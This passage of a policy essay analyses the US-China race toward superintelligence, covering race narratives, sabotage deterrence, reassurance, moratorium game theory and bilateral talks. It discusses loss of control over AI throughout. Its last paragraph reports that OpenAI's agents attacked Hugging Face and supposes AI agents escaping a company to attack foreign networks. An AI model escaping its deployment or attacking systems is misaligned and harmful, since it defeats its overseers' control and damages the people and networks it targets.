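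He recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. It apparently needs one, since CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* found that the United States and its allies could not gather information on Chinese work detailed enough to support rational decisions.

### Who tells the story of a race

If the evidence is this mixed, it is worth asking why so many Americans are sure that there is a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors studied the part that technology companies played, in a 2026 paper that Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises. (One of the co-authors wrote the article, and another edits Transformer.)

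The story of an AI race between America and China has been traced to China's AI plan of 2017. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors used the same warning to ask for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In January 2025 he bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

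The story has supported nearly opposite policies. It helped to justify export controls under President Biden and became an argument for deregulation under Trump. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global competition. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that arms-race talk is a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps others. The Cairo Review describes how, after 2022, a general worry about misuse of AI became a worry that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

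This is good evidence that companies used the story, but weaker evidence that they made officials believe it, since officials could read the Chinese plan themselves. The companies' interests also conflict. Export controls cost Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, most of its Chinese business, which gave it a strong reason to play down the race. The story's critics have ties to interested parties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and also paid for CSET and RAND, two organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

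A claim can be true even if it serves the people who make it. Zuckerberg had an obvious motive in 2018, but Chinese companies did become serious competitors. Motive is a reason to check an estimate, but the older cases suggest it is a poor guide to accuracy. The air force stood to gain from the missile gap and overestimated it. Szilard had nothing to gain from a German bomb, and he overestimated the danger too. McNamara, whose interests ran opposite to the air force's, guessed too low.

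Qian thinks Americans keep seeing China as about to win, even though Chinese models keep scoring behind American ones. In Qian's view, they mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country. Similarly, a real Soviet success in space in 1957 made much larger claims about Soviet missiles easy to believe.

### How American intentions look from China

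Chinese writers also describe an AI race, but with the United States as the country seeking dominance. An article in China-US Focus presents American policy since the Obama administration as one long strategy for leadership in AGI. It includes an executive order that Trump signed in 2019, when few people in Washington talked about AGI, possibly because the Chinese term has a double meaning. *The digital race*, an interview published by the Chinese business school CKGSB, calls the American AI plan of July 2025 a "comprehensive blueprint" for unchallenged technological dominance. Around the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI body to keep the technology from becoming "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises" (quoted in Whelan, *Every penny of available Apple cash needed to back Irish AI development*).

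These readings make American policy look more consistent than it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a government single-mindedly racing China to superintelligence would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. According to an account in The Wire China, the real race to AGI is among American companies. Chinese officials may find that hard to believe when American leaders keep saying that the race is with China.

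Even if China isn't racing now, it might start because it thinks the United States is. The United States armed against hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles that did not exist in 1961, and a few years later the Soviet Union had them. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. Planning for both may be prudent, but a Chinese official who reads the recommendations will find it harder to argue that China can safely wait.

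## What states can do about a rival's expected lead

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead in AI can try to win the race, threaten to sabotage the rival's projects, seek assurances about how the rival will use its lead, or agree with the rival that neither will build the most dangerous systems. The leading government has to choose too, because its safety depends partly on how frightened the others are.

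| Response | What it assumes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | The state can win and can control what it builds | Less time for safety work, and a more frightened rival | The rival wins or attacks, or somebody loses control of their AI |
| Threatening sabotage | The state can recognise a dangerous project and stop it | Constant tension and some risk of war | The attack comes too late, does too little or starts a larger war |
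| Reassurance | A promise can outlast the leader's rise | The leader gives up some freedom to use its lead | The rival doesn't believe the promise, or the leader breaks it |
| Agreement to stop | Both states fear losing control of AI more than they want to win | Delayed benefits and intrusive inspections | One side cheats, or somebody else builds the system |

### Racing for the lead

Advocates of racing usually assume that somebody will build superintelligence, and conclude that a country is safer if it gets there before its rivals. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a healthy lead could use some months of it to make its AI controllable, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rival couldn't pause without falling behind. Amodei similarly argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

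A race might also show sooner which state is ahead. In her essay for the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. If uncertainty about relative strength helps to cause wars, as Fearon's theory implies, then knowing sooner has some value, but only if the losing state can accept being behind.

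The philosopher Leonard Dung and his co-authors Matthew Rendall and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A country that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. Going faster makes losing the race less likely, but it makes war and loss of control more likely.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A nuclear state that was falling behind might let machines make launch decisions. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, each side might believe it would win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its forces. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

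The third risk comes from having less time. Racing developers move researchers and computing power away from safety, and secrecy makes it harder to share what they learn. Having more developers also raises the risk, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 41 per cent chance ($1-0.9^5$) of at least one making that mistake.

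Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that a leader would use its lead to make AI safer. They note that the Trump administration has said it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

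The paper's first risk, that the United States could lose the race, is its weakest argument against racing, because a country can also lose by not racing. This risk counts against racing only if American restraint would lead China to hold back too. The paper's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. That claim fits most of the evidence so far but may not stay true.

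### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* tries to refute the case for racing to build superintelligence by starting from the same assumptions. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. Under those assumptions, a government in China's position should see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might risk a limited war to stop it.

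The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then China would not be racing, and the main reason for an American race would disappear. The United States could try to keep its project secret, but the electricity, chips and researchers involved would probably reveal it. China might also hold off because it thought it could win. In that case the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the lead it was counting on for safety work. The lead also won't last if Chinese spies can steal American models, but stopping them would give China more reason to attack.

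If the same assumptions hold, loss of control is also more likely. Katzke and Futerman think that AI could bring a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Such fast progress would also leave developers the least time to make their systems safe. Even if they succeeded, the few people who controlled a system able to defeat any foreign army could probably overpower their own country's institutions.

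Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. These payoffs illustrate the dilemma, with Arvenia's listed first in each pair.

| | Belmark holds back | Belmark races |
|---|---|---|
| Arvenia holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Arvenia races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The table in *The Manhattan Trap* has the two mixed outcomes the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races. This version matches the paper's description.)

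If Arvenia thinks Belmark will hold back with probability $q$, holding back is worth $10q$ and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$, or $1+q$. Arvenia should therefore hold back if $q$ is above one ninth, which requires very little trust. But this threshold depends on the value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If it were 9, Arvenia would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that Belmark would hold back. If it were 11, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

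The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is therefore that a government may value winning alone more than they suppose. An official can believe that superintelligence would be decisive and still think that American engineers could control it and that China wouldn't dare to attack. In Katzke and Futerman's own example of a rational state that races, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. Katzke and Futerman can answer that an agreement would lower the chance that China builds it. If inspections cut that chance to 5 per cent, the same officials should stop.

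The argument about an unaware rival also overlooks other reasons to race. A country may want the advantage for itself or expect its rival to become aware later, and American companies race one another for profit whatever China does. But Katzke and Futerman are right that the alarm can't be one-sided. Anyone who tells Congress that a Chinese lead would end American independence should expect Chinese officials to reason the same way about an American lead.

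Mathematical models can clarify this disagreement but can't resolve it. A RAND report treats the race as a possible prisoner's dilemma in which each state weighs the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. In both cases, the result depends on how dangerous governments think AI is.

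A country could also compete to spread AI through its economy instead of trying to reach AGI first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition this way, as a marathon rather than a sprint. Wider use of AI in hospitals and factories would make a country richer without giving its rivals a sudden reason to fear for their nuclear weapons. But it would be a poor substitute for pursuing AGI if a rival were about to reach superintelligence.

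### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the threat of sabotage could create a standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would have little reason to make an aggressive bid for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as a description of deterrence that may soon exist, not a call to attack anyone. It argues that states already have the incentive to threaten such projects and the means to do so, such as cyberattacks, and that careful management could keep the threats from leading to war.

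Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. A state that relies on MAIM has to act earlier, based on an estimate of what a rival's project will become, so it needs good intelligence as well as good weapons. If it acts too late or the sabotage fails, it has no second chance.

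Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in fifty is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's spies correctly classify 90 per cent of both the dangerous projects and the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. A government could demand stronger evidence before acting, but there might not be time to collect it during an intelligence explosion.

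Sabotage is also harder when computing is dispersed. If the United States has seven times as much AI computing power as China, as one estimate suggests, China would have to disable six sevenths of it to bring the two countries level. China might achieve more by hitting the few sites that can train the largest models. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that strict security against spies would probably concentrate a project in fewer places, making it more vulnerable to a single attack. A state that spreads its work out to survive sabotage has more buildings and people to protect from spies.

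The most serious objection is that a limited strike could escalate. Katzke and Futerman think that having options short of nuclear war could make an attack more likely, because a state might expect a limited strike to stay limited. They cite a war game about a race for transformative AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, so this is weak evidence about how governments would behave. But a government that had just lost a data centre would have to guess whether its air defences or its missile warning system would be attacked next.

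*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other over AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, concentrate on resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This approach has the advantage of requiring no trust in the rival and no accurate forecast of its progress. It is less useful against a rival that never attacks but becomes much richer.

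### Why RAND thinks an attack is unlikely

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to start a preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

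The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions by listing the variables that create pressure for an attack and applying them to AGI. Rendall and his co-authors cite the working paper when they argue that neither the United States nor China seems likely to go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme.

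The finding about monopolies is plausible for similar reasons. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI has seen what AGI can do and may have better weapons because of it. If so, the leader could be more dangerous than the frightened follower, the opposite of what MAIM assumes. Its position would also closely resemble that of the United States in the late 1940s, when Groves and Churchill wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended and Truman refused.

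The low probability depends partly on leaders' doubts about AI, and those doubts may not last. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI, thinks the RAND study presents government advisers with a dilemma. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the world, they may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say little, leaders will be unprepared. Clark considers the obvious answer, always informing policymakers, open to dispute. Keeping quiet seems unwise, however, because AI companies announce their ambitions in public and a government that learned the truth late would have less time to find a peaceful response.

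### How much time attacks have bought

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq never finished the reactor.

But Iraq's nuclear weapons effort grew after the attack. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and by common estimates the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 over the next decade. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that the bombing gave a drifting programme urgency and money. Others think Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway, in which case Israel gained several years. Both sides can accept that the attack closed one route and pushed Iraq towards another that was harder to detect. In 1991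 coalition aircraft missed much of the secret programme because planners didn't know where it was. UN inspectors found and dismantled it after Iraq's defeat.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and on 22 June American bombers and missiles hit the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had set the programme back by a few months. A Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was one to two years.

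The estimates differed partly because it was unclear what had survived. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes wrecked expensive machinery but also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors afterwards, and they could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

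A delay of a year would matter more in AI than it did in Iran. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, so setting the American models back twelve months could put China ahead. But such a delay would be hard to cause. If better software doubles what a given set of chips can do every six months, a country that lost half its chips and replaced none would regain its current capability in six months. An attacker would have to destroy three quarters of the chips to cause a delay of a year. The victim would probably still have copies of its models, and it could attack the attacker's data centres in return.

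Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 were also far weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. Robert Johnson's doubts in 1964 about bombing China's nuclear programme are closer to the problem the United States and China would face today.

### Promises from a state that may soon need no one

Since attacks achieve so little, a leading state has a reason to make them seem unnecessary to its rivals. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that, even if it had the power, it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival as states. They argue that the United States would do this for its own safety, not as a concession. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to improve its ability to win a war.

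An ordinary promise is weak evidence of peaceful intent because an aggressive government can make it as easily as a peaceful one. A costly signal is a promise that involves some loss for the government making it, and Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Whether keeping its word changes the price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | A public vow that would damage its reputation if it broke it |
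| Sunk cost | At once | No | Spending on research to make AI follow rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | The upkeep of a foreign military base |
| Reducible cost | At once, with money back for good behaviour | Yes | Valuable assets that a third party holds |

Sunk and instalment costs are nearly useless for showing that a government is peaceful. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a peaceful American government, which would therefore spend up to 10 to look trustworthy. An aggressive government would gain the same 10 plus the chance to dominate everyone later. If it valued that chance at 50, it would spend up to 60. It would therefore be willing to match anything the peaceful government spent, so a rival could not use the spending to tell them apart.

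A signal has to increase the penalty for aggression itself, but the "power-shift problem" makes this difficult, because penalties that matter to the United States today may not matter after AI has made it far stronger. Other countries punish a state for breaking its word by refusing to deal with it later, but this matters little to a state that no longer needs them. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it.

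The "type-shift problem" is that a government's intentions may change. A promise made in 2026 would have to bind whoever is in office when the AI arrives, and that person's intentions might also change once they had so much power. China could therefore fear the next U.S. president even if it believed everything the current one said.

Patell and Guest suggest some modest steps that the United States could take soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and let more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes. Congress could also take more control over decisions to use force, though the Trump administration held that it didn't need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran. One earlier bill to strengthen Congress's role covered only combat operations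 that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

Patell and Guest also discuss putting assets in escrow, which means handing them to a third party that returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. They think computer chips are a good candidate. The United States could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. Setting the right amount is also hard, because a deposit that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

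### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee goes further and takes away the ability to crush a rival, so the rival's safety no longer depends on who is president. The United States might build AI that lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that had them but always refused to use them against another state. Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression.

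If such guarantees worked, they would solve both the power-shift and the type-shift problem, but Patell and Guest acknowledge that they are far off. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. An adversary would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed, and ruling out secret systems would probably require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. AI that did only peaceful science could still make discoveries with military uses, and a safe system might help build an unsafe successor. A guarantee that no later government could remove would also be dangerous if its rules turned out to be wrong and people wanted to correct them.

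Patell and Guest argue, more hopefully, that complete reassurance may not be necessary. An adversary will probably doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to destroy other states. In the simplified model of preventive war described earlier, Belmark attacked if it thought its power was more than about 21 per cent likely to collapse. If Belmark sees a 24 per cent chance that Arvenia will gain the ability to crush it, and is certain that Arvenia would do so, it attacks. If promises and inspections persuade Belmark that Arvenia would be only 80 per cent likely to use that ability, the overall danger falls to about 19 per cent and Belmark doesn't attack. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but weak promises can clearly matter when a government is close to undecided.

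Reassurance can also backfire. New rules for AI weapons might convince an adversary that such weapons were nearly ready. Promises from Washington would have to cover private companies too, because foreign governments may not see them as separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

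### When self-interest favours stopping

An agreement not to build superintelligence would remove the need to trust a future superpower, but each state would have to expect the other to comply. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when a moratorium would be in each state's own interest. (The paper has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.)

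In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets $1-W$, where $W$ measures how much the winner gains over the loser. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a cost $C$. A winner that paused is perfectly safe, but a winner that raced loses control 15 per cent of the time. A state with probability $p$ of winning and safety level $s$, whose rival has safety level $s'$, can expect

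$$p\,[s-(1-s)C]+(1-p)\,[s'(1-W)-(1-s')C],$$

where $s$ is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A state is more likely to win if it races while its rival pauses. In the paper's main case, racing multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5, which raises its chance from 50 to 82 per cent if the two were level. The table shows what one of two level rivals can expect when the winner takes everything ($W=1$).

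| Cost of losing control ($C$) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

The outcome changes at two values of $C$. Write $B$ for the speed advantage of racing (1.5 in this case) and $r$ for the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state pauses in response to a pause if

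$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,r-1,$$

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,r-1,$$

where $s$ is 0.85. For level rivals these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Above 8.9 each stops without needing a treaty. In between, they are in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and inspections could make the difference.

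A smaller prize makes stopping easier. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's benefit ($W=0.7$), the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who would win also makes stopping easier, because racing then gives a less reliable advantage. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty cuts the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

Unequal rivals behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and $C$ is 2. The leader then does better by pausing, whether or not the follower races. The follower races because that raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". In this model, the country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, whereas American debates usually treat the United States as the country that would give something up by stopping.

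That result depends on the model's odd treatment of a pause as a slow and perfectly safe race that one state still wins. A follower that pauses therefore accepts a 90 per cent chance that the leader will dominate it. On a scale where being dominated is worth 0 and dominating is worth 1, racing is worth 0.18 to the follower in the same example and the model's pause is worth 0.10. A real moratorium would leave both states roughly where they are now, so the follower would accept one if it valued its present independence at more than 0.18. Most governments surely would, so the model probably makes a moratorium look less attractive to China than it would be.

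In other respects the model is too optimistic. In the model, both states agree on how bad losing control would be, they choose only once, and neither can cheat. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the first two simplifications and say that states could fail to reach an agreement if they had no way to verify it. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is hard to accept while companies build the most advanced models in the same data centres that serve their customers. Rendall and his co-authors argue that, in the longer term, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A moratorium might then delay superintelligence for years, but not permanently.

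Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very damaging. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but the polling is American, and the model depends on the views of the leaders who decide. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, though the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion suggests that some people in Beijing share the concern.

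### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. As of early October, the next exchange was due by November. Neither measure limits what either country may build, so this is still a long way from a moratorium.

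According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence", but China's statement of 26 September calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in wording may be only diplomatic, but a moratorium would require both governments to agree on what they were banning.

Cooperation on safety would be an easier start, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It didn't have to trust Soviet intentions to do that. A channel for communicating about AI incidents could also be useful without such trust. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging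 Face in July, Chinese officials would need to find out quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack.
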